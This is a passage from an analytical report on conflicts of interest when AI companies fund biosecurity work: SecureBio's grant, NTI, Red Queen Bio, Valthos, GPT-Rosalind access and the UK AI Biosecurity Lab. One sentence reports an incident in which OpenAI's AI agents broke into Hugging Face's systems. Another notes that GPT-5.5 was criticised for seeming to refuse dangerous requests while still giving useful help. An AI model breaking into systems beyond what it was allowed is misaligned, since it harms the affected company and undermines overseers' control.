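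A restricted account can't rule out indirect benefits either. If a large grant pays for Detection, SecureBio may be able to direct unrestricted donations to its AI division instead. The separate budgets make this easier to see, at least for SecureBio's own managers, but don't prevent it.

### Whether the grant could soften criticism

Kaufman's best evidence that the firewall holds is the GPT-5.5 assessment of April 2026, in which the AI division criticised the model for seeming to refuse dangerous requests while still giving useful help. The grant was then at what he considers its most sensitive stage. SecureBio had worked on it for months and received encouraging signals, but no decision. The division's leaders knew this when they published the assessment.

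The episode is more informative because they knew about the grant. If they hadn't, their report would show only that they weren't influenced by money they didn't know about. The Foundation approved the grant after the criticism had appeared, so it evidently didn't require silence about the company's products as a condition of funding.

One episode can rule out the crudest forms of control, such as an understanding that SecureBio would publish nothing unfavourable while it waited for an answer, but it can't show how often a conflict leads to softer criticism. The account also comes from the recipient, who had good reason to tell it. If another group had quietly dropped a criticism while hoping for a grant, there would probably be no public record. The incentives also change over time, since SecureBio was hoping for a first grant in April but by the middle of 2027 may have staff and equipment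 that depend on a second.

The critic who objected to SecureBio's testing fees also argued that a grant lasting several years would have shown more respect for SecureBio's independence, because SecureBio wouldn't have to return to the same donor so soon. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a strategic mistake. A longer grant would give the AI division more time to publish without a renewal decision pending. But it wouldn't help much if Detection grew during that time until it couldn't manage without the Foundation.

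Kaufman has promised that if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the evaluators, he will say so publicly and do what he can to stop it, up to resigning. The critic replied that SecureBio would just replace him with someone who had fewer scruples. A public resignation would still do some harm to both SecureBio and the Foundation. However, the promise depends on Kaufman noticing the pressure, which would be difficult if it were the gradual drift he fears. He has asked the public to point out anything from SecureBio that is unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly negative because SecureBio is overcorrecting.

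The second danger is that detection can raise money more easily when the AI division reports alarming results. In announcing the grant, SecureBio explained the urgency partly by citing its own evaluations, in which frontier models outscored every human expert tested in their area. A donor tied to OpenAI might hope for reassuring findings about OpenAI's models, while colleagues who build defences benefit from worrying ones. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could yield to both by describing the general danger in strong terms and one company's safeguards favourably.

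Tests with fixed scoring, such as SecureBio's BioTIER, give some protection against bias, because it would be difficult to favour OpenAI in the scores without changing the prompts or the marking. It would be easier to favour OpenAI in SecureBio's written judgements. Readers can look for drift in OpenAI's favour by comparing how SecureBio describes similar scores from different companies.

A related argument followed Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His statement shows that someone with a formal tie to OpenAI can still criticise it bluntly in public. But a commenter on a copy of the statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, claimed that affiliation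 with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". This is personal testimony about people who joined OpenAI or its board. A grant recipient has a looser tie, and SecureBio's division for testing models is not entitled to any of the money.

### Whether better defences could weaken safeguards

When Kaufman told his colleagues about his first conversation with Shavit, their main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" He thought this was fair in many ways, since OpenAI's progress was making SecureBio's job harder. But other companies were moving quickly too, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped.

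His colleagues' reaction points to a deeper objection, that companies might treat outside defences as a substitute for safeguards inside their models. A company decides how strong its safeguards must be by estimating how much harm a failure could cause. If it believes a surveillance system would catch an outbreak early, it will lower that estimate, which may then justify weaker safeguards or a faster release. The new defence would then benefit the public less than it seemed to, and the public could end up worse off if the company overestimated how well the defence worked.

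Kaufman accepts that the effect is real but thinks it is small, because SecureBio's system would give earlier warning of an attack without coming close to preventing all the harm, and it covers only one of several paths to a biological disaster. He originally argued that reputational damage, legal liability and moral concern would influence a company's investment in safeguards far more than a grant could. He also argued that if side effects of this kind outweighed the benefits of defence, people who wanted a safer world ought to do visibly dangerous work to frighten others into acting, which he considered an obviously terrible idea.

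That argument is effective against the strongest version of the objection, in which better defences leave everyone less safe. It has less force against the more modest claim that companies will become somewhat less careful and cancel part of the benefit. The size of that loss depends on how companies make decisions, and neither Kaufman nor his critic has direct evidence about that.

The critic doubted that reputation, law and conscience would restrain OpenAI, citing its handling of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that the restraints weren't strong enough to keep it from very dangerous work. But he argued that if commercial competition was already pushing OpenAI to move as fast as it could, a $17.2 million grant for detecting outbreaks would hardly make matters worse.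 He also asked how refusing the money would help stop anyone from developing dangerous capabilities.

Kaufman's argument is more convincing when applied to a single grant. The critic describes a company that ignores risk, and such a company would have little reason to respond to a small reduction in it. The substitution argument better fits a moderately careful company, which weighs dangers and might change its mind when they shrink. The argument would also matter more if the Foundation spent billions on defences. Kaufman says that a world with defences strong enough to make model safeguards unnecessary would be fantastic. The dangerous period comes before that, when defences exist and attract publicity but still have large gaps.

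### Whether the grant gives OpenAI political cover

Kaufman worries most that OpenAI could cite the grant as proof that it is dealing with biological risk, even though the money came from the Foundation. If legislators or the public then eased their pressure, OpenAI might avoid more expensive measures that would reduce the danger more. This could happen even if the company's view of the risk stayed the same, so political cover is a separate problem from substitution.

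He doubts that SecureBio is an especially good choice for a donor seeking publicity. Many people still regard defence against engineered pathogens as science fiction, and the Foundation could win more goodwill by rebuilding schools after storms or paying for children to visit museums. This is probably true of the general public but less convincing for the officials and legislators who decide how to regulate biological risks from AI. OpenAI has most reason to fear pressure from these policymakers, and a grant to a respected biosecurity organisation is much more relevant to them than museum visits for children.

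Kaufman would reject the excuse when a company offers it. He urges people to keep up the pressure on OpenAI and its competitors, but considers advocacy for regulation even more important because no company gains by slowing down alone. The critic also wanted him to begin every SecureBio report with a warning that AI development creates more risk than detection could prevent. Kaufman personally agrees with the warning but thinks it would distract readers from the technical work and lead many to dismiss it.

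There is a case for keeping political argument out of the technical reports, as Kaufman does. An official who wants to know how much influenza virus infected people shed into wastewater should be able to get a reliable answer without it. But this also benefits the donor, because the reports will show what its money achieved without mentioning what its associated company does to increase the danger. Kaufman tries to correct for this by speaking openly outside the reports, but many other recipients of such grants could say nothing.

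The critic also asked what would have happened without OpenAI's money. Kaufman estimates that refusing only funds linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing all funds linked to other AI companies too, including their employees' donations, would have done far more damage.

Six months is a substantial delay for a one-year project, particularly if the danger is growing as fast as SecureBio believes. But the estimate also suggests that SecureBio could have survived without the grant, which should make it easier for its evaluators to resist pressure later. It also weakens any claim that there was no other way to do the work. Accepting the grant mainly saved time, and it left a lasting question about SecureBio's reports on OpenAI. The decision would have been easy for an organisation that only detects outbreaks, but SecureBio also tests models. Under Apollo Research's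 rule against other grants from companies it evaluates, SecureBio might have had to refuse.

Nobody can check Kaufman's estimate, because the other donors never had to decide whether to provide the money. He may have been too confident about raising it elsewhere. If so, accepting it did more good than he claims, and SecureBio is also more dependent than he thinks.

### OpenAI's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative

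In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for research grants, this time funded by the company itself. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit that produced the framework for managed access to biological AI tools. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI committed $1 million to the 14 grants in total, but it is not clear how much NTI received. An equal split would give each organisation about $71,000.

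The credits may be worth much more than the cash. Scientific American reports that each recipient can get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, but the Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) gives $1 million as the limit for all 14 projects combined. The credits could be worth up to 14 times as much as the cash if the limit is per recipient, but no more than the cash if it is shared. NTI plans to use its credits to label information so that it can analyse more.

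NTI is studying how experts in different countries can share information about biological threats from AI. Laws on designing or altering organisms vary between countries, so researchers and AI developers may not know what they are allowed to tell each other. Hayley Severance, who helps to lead NTI's work on global biological policy, told Scientific American that the project would identify these barriers and possible ways around them. She is especially worried that AI could help skilled attackers do more sophisticated or more precisely targeted work.

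This research is useful and inexpensive, but OpenAI has a stake in its conclusions. It is one of the developers that would share information under any new system, so recommendations about what companies should disclose, to whom and how soon would affect it. OpenAI might reasonably prefer a confidential exchange among experts to a duty to inform regulators, though there is no sign that it has tried to steer NTI towards either. The projects follow from a policy framework published in June, in which OpenAI promised to support independently run institutions in testing policy ideas. They last six months, and results are due in 2027.

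A grant of this size would probably not make NTI dependent on OpenAI. Publishing the exact sum would let others confirm that, and there is no security reason to withhold it. It would also help people judge NTI's other work, since NTI is planning a working group on biological evaluations and wants to define risk levels for AI tools. If that work produces a standard, its readers should know that NTI has received money from a developer the standard may affect, even if the sum was small.

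### OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio

Investments differ from grants because the company gets a stake in the recipient. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million seed round, an early sale of shares, in Red Queen Bio. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*, the start-up aims to use AI models and automated laboratories to find biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medicines against them in advance. Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures also invested. OpenAI's share of the $15 million is not public. Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News* puts the start-up's total funding at $36 million by September 2026, but this figure is unconfirmed.

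The original Reuters report, Seetharaman's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025), gives the best account of the conflicts of interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and board member Nicole Seligman had earlier invested in Helix Nano, the developer of mRNA medicines from which the start-up grew. Through those investments, they were to receive shares in the start-up as part of the transaction. Seetharaman does not report that either received cash or bought new shares in the round.

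Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also had an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI valued his stake at less than $2,500. Seetharaman gives no value for Altman's or Seligman's shares, although those values are more important for judging the conflict. A large holding might matter to a wealthy chief executive in a way that a few thousand dollars would not.

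According to an OpenAI spokesperson, these executives left the approval to the chief compliance officer and the directors who had no conflict of interest. OpenAI also disclosed the executives' interests when it announced the deal. But the people who approved it were colleagues of those who stood to gain, and the compliance officer worked for a company that Altman runs. An outside valuation of the shares, or a published summary of why the directors chose this start-up over others, would have been stronger protection.

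The companies also had a relationship before the investment. Kwon told Reuters that Helix Nano had worked with OpenAI to create tests of biological risk. If Altman already held his stake in Helix Nano by then, OpenAI was working on safety tests with a company in which its chief executive had invested. The spokesperson's account of who stepped aside covers only the later investment. Nothing suggests that the tests were poor, but a full disclosure would include how OpenAI chose Helix Nano for that work and whether Altman was involved.

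### Valthos and its other investors

OpenAI's earlier investment in Valthos involved more outside money. OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025) lists OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital as the investors behind Valthos's $30 million. How much each contributed is not public, although some headlines give the impression that OpenAI provided all of it. OpenAI invested in Valthos through its start-up fund, whereas the company itself led the round for Red Queen Bio.

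Valthos had nine employees when it announced its funding in October 2025. According to GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025), its founders were Kathleen McMahon, a former executive at the data company Palantir, and Tess van Stekelenburg of Lux Capital. Lux, one of the investors, therefore backed a company that one of its own people had helped to start. This is common in venture capital, but it makes Lux's investment weaker evidence of the start-up's quality than an unconnected investor's would be.

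Valthos's other shareholders can weaken OpenAI's influence. If OpenAI wanted Valthos to avoid criticising AI models, Founders Fund and Lux would have little reason to agree unless doing so also helped Valthos's business. They offer less protection against Valthos exaggerating the threat of biological attacks, because all three investors could profit if governments became more worried and bought more of its software.

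### How a donor's incentives differ from an investor's

Valthos and SecureBio both aim to detect biological attacks early, and both use wastewater data. Valthos raised money by selling shares, while SecureBio received a grant.

| | SecureBio Detection | NTI | Red Queen Bio | Valthos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | OpenAI and three other named investors | OpenAI's start-up fund, Founders Fund and Lux Capital |
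| Form | Restricted grant | Grant and credits | Shares | Shares |
| Sum | $17.2 million | Undisclosed part of $1 million | $15 million round | $30 million round |
| Work | Sequencing wastewater and nasal swabs | Sharing information across borders | Finding threats and designing medicines | Early-warning software |
| Likely source of future income | More grants or government money | More grants | Investors and buyers of medicines | Investors and government customers |

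A grant gives the donor no share of any profit, but recipients often need another grant, which encourages them to choose projects the donor likes. A start-up also needs to please its investors, but it can stop asking them for money if it finds enough customers. Those customers may then be a better check on its work than any donor, because a government that buys an early-warning system can test whether it works. Until then, an investor may have more power than a donor, because lead investors often negotiate a seat on the board or a say in later funding rounds. Seetharaman does not report whether OpenAI received either at Red Queen Bio.

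The prospect of profit is probably not the main conflict for OpenAI itself. The company was worth about $500 billion around the time of the Red Queen deal, so the entire $15 million round was about 0.003% of its value. OpenAI has more to gain from a better reputation and from the argument that technology can solve the problem. Kwon told Reuters that "more technology" was one of the best ways to reduce the risk, and that OpenAI wanted to make the whole ecosystem more resilient. He may be right, but Kaufman's worries about substitution and political cover apply here too. An investor can also mention the success of a company it partly owns more often, and take more credit for it, than a donor can for someone else's project.

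Red Queen Bio's law firm, Goodwin (2025), describes it as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. OpenAI's business has the same form. This status gives directors some freedom to put safety ahead of income, but it doesn't determine what they should do when the public purpose conflicts with the interests of a major shareholder.

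Such a conflict could easily arise at Red Queen Bio, which works with frontier AI companies to identify new risks. Suppose it discovered that an OpenAI model could help to design a dangerous pathogen that no existing medicine could treat. It would have good reason to warn OpenAI privately and start work on a medicine. A public warning might be hazardous, and it would also embarrass OpenAI, an important investor. If the flaw were in a competitor's model, Red Queen Bio would instead have a commercial incentive to publicise it. The competitor might also hesitate to share sensitive information with a company partly owned by OpenAI.

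SecureBio could face the same choice, but it has published rules on what developers may remove from its evaluation reports, and its grant places no limits on publication. A start-up usually has more to keep secret, since its methods are part of what it sells. SecureBio also expects other donors and governments to learn from its project what a larger system would cost and deliver, which would be useful even if the Foundation gave it no more money. Valthos and Red Queen Bio could offer something similar by letting a government laboratory test their products and publish the results without the hazardous details.

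## Free model access and computing credits

AI companies also support biosecurity by offering model credits and trusted access to versions that the public can't use. The access can matter more than the credits, because a health agency with a large budget could pay for its own use of a model but would still need the developer's approval to use a restricted version.

### How an organisation gets access to GPT-Rosalind

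Since May 2026 OpenAI has offered two routes to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. Teams that build defensive tools can apply to the Rosalind Biodefense programme. OpenAI promises to pay for accepted teams' use of the model and help them launch their tools. Government teams in the United States and allied countries can separately request trusted access for approved work in public health or biodefence. OpenAI doesn't mention whether government teams pay.

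OpenAI then vets the applicant using the criteria in its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. The company prioritizes projects that have a clearly defensive or public purpose and are limited enough for someone to evaluate. It also wants partners with relevant expertise who will have specialists review the model's work and test it in practice. The plan leaves out who at OpenAI makes the decision, how long it takes and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

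An approved team may use the model for work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks, screening DNA orders and developing vaccines, as well as for non-medical measures such as better masks and cleaner air. It may not use the model for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a disease agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread. OpenAI defines this research according to a US executive order, or any American rules that replace it. The ban is sensible, but relying on American rules to define it means that the White House could change what a foreign partner may do with the model without consulting that partner's government.

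Monitoring continues after approval. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced abilities and monitor account activity. OpenAI's plan mentions controls on individual users and "appropriate monitoring", but doesn't specify whether the company's staff can read a partner's conversations or see only automatic warnings. Partners' contracts may include more detail.

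OpenAI can also narrow or revoke access "as circumstances change". It might have to act quickly if someone stole a partner's password, or if researchers discovered that the model was more dangerous than they had thought. But the wording would also cover a change in the company's commercial strategy, and the plan includes no promise of notice or a chance to object.

### What the first partners planned to do

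OpenAI named three large institutions as partners at the launch, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* adds two DNA-screening groups, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA. The right-hand column below gives examples of results that would show whether the model had helped, but the partners have not announced these results as targets.

| Partner | Plan | A result that would show progress |
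|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Combine AI with supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design and assess treatments for new threats | More of the chosen candidates succeed in the laboratory than with existing methods |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Build the model into a protein-engineering platform, to screen altered enzymes faster | Less time and money for each useful enzyme |
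| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Speed up vaccine development, including for the current Ebola outbreak | Days saved at a named step, without more errors |
| Fourth Eon and SecureDNA | Use the model in DNA screening | Fewer dangerous sequences missed and fewer harmless orders flagged |

The programme's public record so far consists of plans, which is normal for a launch. Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its June plan contains a measured result. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said only that his team was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data and choose stronger candidates. Johns Hopkins intended to integrate the model but had not yet done so. CEPI received access for its 100 Days Mission, an effort to develop vaccines against epidemic threats much faster, but OpenAI didn't describe a specific task.

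DNA screening may produce the clearest evidence. Bind, a software company, writes on its blog that this work focuses on screening sequences by function rather than resemblance. Wittmann and colleagues thought no such system was ready for use, so a working one would be an advance. A screening group could test its existing software, a version that uses GPT-Rosalind and a version that uses a cheaper model on the same dangerous and harmless sequences, then count the errors. Without the cheaper model, a good result would show that AI had helped, but not that the group needed OpenAI's restricted model.

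OpenAI has set itself a fair standard for such tests. In its plan, it calls for measurements that distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress, and commits to publishing high-level findings where they would help the field without creating information hazards. The plan leaves unclear whether a partner could independently publish a disappointing finding. If OpenAI alone decided which findings would help the field, the public might hear mainly about the successes.

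### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on free model access on a much larger scale. Its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's 24 October announcement, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab accounts for £100 million of the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

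| Contributor | Contribution to the lab | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Money | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models | None given |
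| Basecamp Research, a British company | Its AI models for biology, and technical expertise | None given |

The companies' promises differ in strength. OpenAI has promised a fixed sum, while Anthropic has promised up to a maximum amount, which also seems to cover trusted access and staff time. The Cabinet Office doesn't explain how Anthropic priced those. Google DeepMind has promised that its scientists will collaborate, but it "will look to provide" access to its models, which is closer to an intention than a commitment.

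The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, and the government wants it to be autonomous enough to move as fast as a company. Reid sees it as part of a British strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing government departments. Independence from ministers could protect the lab's scientists from the kind of instruction that stopped CAISI from publishing. It doesn't protect them from pressure from suppliers, and it may remove some of the checks that apply inside a department.

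A scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and non-profit organisations will support the lab. The Cabinet Office promised further details. Such committees usually advise on research and don't normally appoint the director, approve the budget or decide what to do when a supplier objects to a publication. The announcement doesn't mention a board that would do these things, or whether the committee's industry members could come from the companies that supply the credits.

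Stan pointed out that the government had not named a director, site or start date for the lab, or said over what period it would spend the £100 million. It appears to have made no appointments in the weeks after the announcement. The government can therefore still write conflict-of-interest rules before the lab has staff or working practices to defend. Adding them would be harder once research depended on the companies' models.

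Those rules would need to cover the lab's work with Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, as well as its own research. The work with the MHRA is meant to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of medicines designed by AI. OpenAI sells a model for drug discovery, and Basecamp and Google DeepMind also develop AI for biology, so all three have an interest in how strict that regulation is. A lab that relies on their goodwill could still give the regulator sound advice, but the regulator should know exactly what the lab receives from each company.

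Public criticism has extended to the government's wider AI package. Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, called it a "shopping list of projects" that lacked a strategy, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. The package totals about £600 million and includes cyber defence, chip design and £120 million more for UK AISI. The lab at least has a defined purpose, but outsiders cannot yet see who will run it or on what terms it will receive its models.

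### What £100 million in credits is worth

The Cabinet Office says the lab has up to £300 million in support, a total that combines public money with the companies' commitments. Paul's report for the radio station LBC, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, uses the same total in its headline. The lab can use public money to pay a virologist, buy a sequencing machine or rent another company's model, but WAM reports that it can spend model credits only on the donor's own models.

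AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose that a model costs $20 per million output tokens, the ones it writes. At the exchange rate of $1 to £0.7472 in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, £100 million is about $134 million:

$134 million ÷ $20 × 1 million tokens = 6.7 trillion tokens

The allowance is about 5 trillion words. If 100 researchers shared it evenly over three years of 250 working days each, each researcher would have about 89 million tokens a day. Nobody could read that much text, so much of the gift would go unused unless the lab ran automated systems that worked through large datasets or carried out long tasks with little supervision.

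The $20 price is only an illustration. Real prices differ between models and change often, and companies usually charge separately for the text a model reads. At $10 per million tokens, the same credits would buy 13.4 trillion tokens, and at $40 only about 3.3 trillion. Because the donor sets the price, a company that promises credits worth a fixed number of pounds still controls how much work they will buy, unless the contract also fixes the price.

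The list price of the credits also differs from what they cost the donor and what they are worth to the lab. As a hypothetical example, suppose that running the model costs the company 30p for every £1 it charges. Suppose too that the lab would have spent £20 million of its own money on this model anyway, and values each further £1 of use at list price at only 25p because it would rather have had staff or equipment.

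| Hypothetical value of £100 million in credits, all used | Company has spare computers | Company has more customers than it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| At list price | £100 million | £100 million |
| Cost to the company | £30 million | £100 million |
| Value to the lab | £40 million | £40 million |

The £40 million in value to the lab is the £20 million it saves plus a quarter of the remaining £80 million. If the company has spare computers, the credits cost it only £30 million, so they help the lab more than the same amount in cash would. The best economic argument for gifts in kind is that they can be worth more to the recipient than they cost the donor. But if the company has to turn away paying customers, it loses £100 million in sales to provide £40 million in value, and a cash grant between those two amounts would be better for both.

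Neither case justifies adding £100 million in credits to £100 million in cash. A clearer announcement would give the number of tokens or hours of computing, the price used to value them, the expiry date and, later, the amount used. The company could publish all of this without revealing its own costs, which it may want to keep secret for commercial reasons.

The gift is also small relative to the donors' spending. CNA puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so the company's maximum contribution, even at list price, would be about 1% of one year's expenses. Such a small share can still pay for a great deal of research, but it suggests that Anthropic could afford the gift for goodwill alone, whether or not the lab produced anything useful.

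Companies have committed $2.4 billion to the US Genesis Mission, which is for science in general. That is about nine times what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the British lab. The value of any computing or model use included in those commitments depends on the same pricing choices. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research earlier in October, according to Stan. Computing time can be more flexible than model credits because researchers may be able to run models from several developers on it.

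### Depending on one supplier

Researchers who use a model every day adapt their work to it. They learn which instructions it follows well, write software that connects it to their data, and check its results on particular tasks. If they change models, they have to repeat some of this work. That is inconvenient in ordinary research but more serious in an outbreak warning system, where a new model might miss signals that the old one caught. The team would have to test the new model on past outbreaks before relying on it, and might have to do this while another outbreak is under way.

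A company can cause such a change without any dispute by retiring an old model, altering its safeguards or raising its prices. OpenAI can also narrow access, which adds a risk for work near the boundary of permitted use. For example, the model might suddenly refuse questions from a team studying how a virus escapes vaccines.

Governments can also interrupt the supply. The US export controls on two of Anthropic's models came out of a dispute in which the British lab would have had no say. Spencer worried that closer alignment with EU rules might hinder British access to American technology. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying of the October package that the country could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The package includes money for British chips and AI companies, but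 most of the model access promised to the lab comes from American companies.

The end of the credits is easier to foresee. The government has not published how long they will last, so suppose the lab spreads the £200 million in credits and the £100 million in public money evenly over five years. Each year it would use £40 million of models at list price and have £20 million in cash. To keep using the models at the same rate after that, it would have to pay twice its former annual cash budget. Prices might fall by then, and the lab might negotiate a discount, but the companies would know how much it depended on them.

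Free access can therefore work like a trial offer. In its plan, OpenAI suggests that governments modernise the way they buy technology and help successful pilots become permanent. This is reasonable advice, because health agencies often buy technology too slowly, but it would also turn users of free models into paying customers. A lab that received free access should judge a later purchase as it would any other, by seeking a competing bid and testing the model against cheaper ones.

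Governments can also provide support in kind. Britain has offered a new Fundamental AI Research Lab up to £40 million over six years, along with computing from the AI Research Resource, the country's public computing network, according to a government press release. The lab knows how long its money should last, and no AI company can withdraw its computing. However, public computing can't replace access to every commercial model, because the developers of the most capable models usually don't let customers run their own copies.

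### When a company vets public bodies

Governments normally vet their contractors, but under trusted access a contractor also vets the government. OpenAI decides whether a public health team has a suitable purpose, enough expertise and proper controls. It has good reason to check, because a government employee can misuse a model or lose a password, and some states have run secret weapons programmes. Giving powerful biological tools to anyone with an official email address would be careless.

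But private vetting gives a company influence over which research can proceed. In *Anthropic Park 2*, a weekly essay on risky virology research, Wain-Hobson quotes an academic who raised this objection after Anthropic published its five cases of suspected biological misuse. The academic worried that companies could decide whether a type of research was dangerous and "then they can just shut it down". Wain-Hobson was glad that a company had reported the cases. He thought that academics had defended dangerous experiments before, and that conscientious researchers wouldn't try to hide who they were, as the users in Anthropic's cases had.

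Both sides have a point. A company may block legitimate work that it doesn't understand, and scientists may approve dangerous work by their colleagues. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the five users voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails against such use. That should trouble both sides, because Anthropic could have allowed the work and another company still might. A public authority with power over both decisions would at least have to apply one standard to every developer.

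The main difficulty for a public body is that it has no way to challenge a refusal. OpenAI has not published how many applicants it accepts or why it rejects others. There is no evidence that it has rejected anyone for criticising the company or working with a competitor, but outsiders could not detect such rejections from the criteria alone, because a phrase such as "trusted" partner leaves much to the company's judgement.

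The government route also leaves out some of the countries that might need it most. Only selected American and allied public bodies can use it, whereas private and non-profit developers anywhere may apply for sponsorship. A health ministry facing an outbreak in a country that isn't an American ally might have to rely on an organisation such as CEPI. OpenAI may have little choice, because the American government could object to wider access. But pathogens cross borders, so a warning system that only allies can use would protect those allies less well than one open to more countries.

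### Confidential government data

AI developers' need to monitor users conflicts with governments' need for secrecy. A developer or its software has to examine a request to tell whether it is dangerous. Seeing more of a conversation helps the developer detect misuse, but also shows it more of the government's work.

The information could be very sensitive. The British initiative brings the lab together with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* also describes faster progress on data capabilities and investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. Data from such bodies might identify patients or farms, or show which pathogens the country's surveillance would miss. Even without the data, a series of questions from officials to a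 model could reveal which threat worried them.

OpenAI promises strong data protections, authorised users and expert review for its government partners. Its plan doesn't define those protections, and the Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't cover data. The important terms would include where the company stores conversations and for how long, which employees can read them, whether it may use them to train or improve its models, and whether a foreign court or government could demand them. A summary of these terms would be of little help to an attacker, so there is no strong security reason to withhold it.

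An institution can reduce the problem by running a model on its own computers, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's models on Venado. That keeps data closer to its owner, but it also makes misuse harder for the company to see, so the institution has to do more of the monitoring. For narrower tasks, a small specialised model might be enough. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a Wired article, the start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Such a tool would let an agency keep its samples and results to itself, but buyers would need an independent test of the developer's claim.

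### What defenders gain, and how several suppliers help

Whether these risks are worth accepting depends partly on what defenders could do without the offer. A small non-profit that screens DNA orders may be unable to pay for millions of model requests, and it can't easily pass the cost on if its service is cheap or free. Attackers don't have to wait for a grant, and OpenAI argues that defenders should have strong tools before less responsible people can use similar ones. Better screening even a year earlier could justify some dependence on the sponsor, if sponsored access makes that possible, particularly for an organisation that doesn't also evaluate the sponsor's models.

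The argument for free access is strongest when the model can be replaced later. A team might use it to search old papers, write ordinary software or suggest vaccine candidates for laboratory testing, and the results remain useful if OpenAI withdraws access. The argument is weaker when the model has to keep running, as in a daily outbreak alert, because the team needs a substitute before it starts to rely on the free version. Free access also does little for defences limited by something other than a lack of AI. SecureBio's Detection division, for example, needed disposable parts and chemicals, which model credits can't buy.

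The British lab has some protection because it will have several suppliers. Its researchers could give the same problem to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and investigate any differences in the answers. They could also keep working if one company revoked access, and each company would find it harder to demand favours from a lab that could turn to its rival. To get these benefits, the lab would have to test its important systems regularly on a second model, which takes staff time. It would also need enough credits from both companies, because one company's credits can't pay for the other's models.

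Having several suppliers doesn't protect against every shared risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so one change in US export rules could affect all three. Basecamp is British, but specialised biology models can't do everything a general model can. Companies could also adopt the same restriction for the same safety reason, leaving no way round it, which might sometimes be the right outcome.

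The lab's best protection is its public money, provided that it doesn't commit all of it to work that needs free models. With that money, it can keep paying its scientists even if the companies dislike their findings, and it can buy access from another developer or run a model whose weights anyone can download. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic funding, which could strengthen the lab's independence, or weaken it if the donor were an organization such as the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on one of the suppliers.

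## How funding can shape findings and research priorities

A company can influence research without dictating the findings, by choosing which questions to fund, advising on study design, keeping its own unfavorable results private, or being the most likely source of a researcher's next grant. Researchers have measured some of these effects in studies of medicine, nutrition, tobacco and social media. No known study has measured them in AI biosecurity, so the evidence from other fields can suggest where to look for bias but can't establish how much there is.

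### How money influences research without orders

Companies can influence research before any result exists by choosing which questions to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research into causes of harm other than its product. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects in a sample of food-industry research concerned lack of exercise, and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if every project was accurate, together they would have drawn attention away from what the companies sell.

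A funder can also favour certain scientists without changing anyone's mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a mathematical model to explain how. Scientists start with different methods, a company supports those whose methods tend to produce results that suit it, and these scientists then publish more than their colleagues. Suppose ten teams each publish one study a year on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Five set tasks so hard that almost nobody finishes, so they rarely detect any help, while the other five set easier tasks. If a sponsor pays the first five to double their output, their share of published studies rises from half to two thirds, although no team has changed its methods or conclusions.

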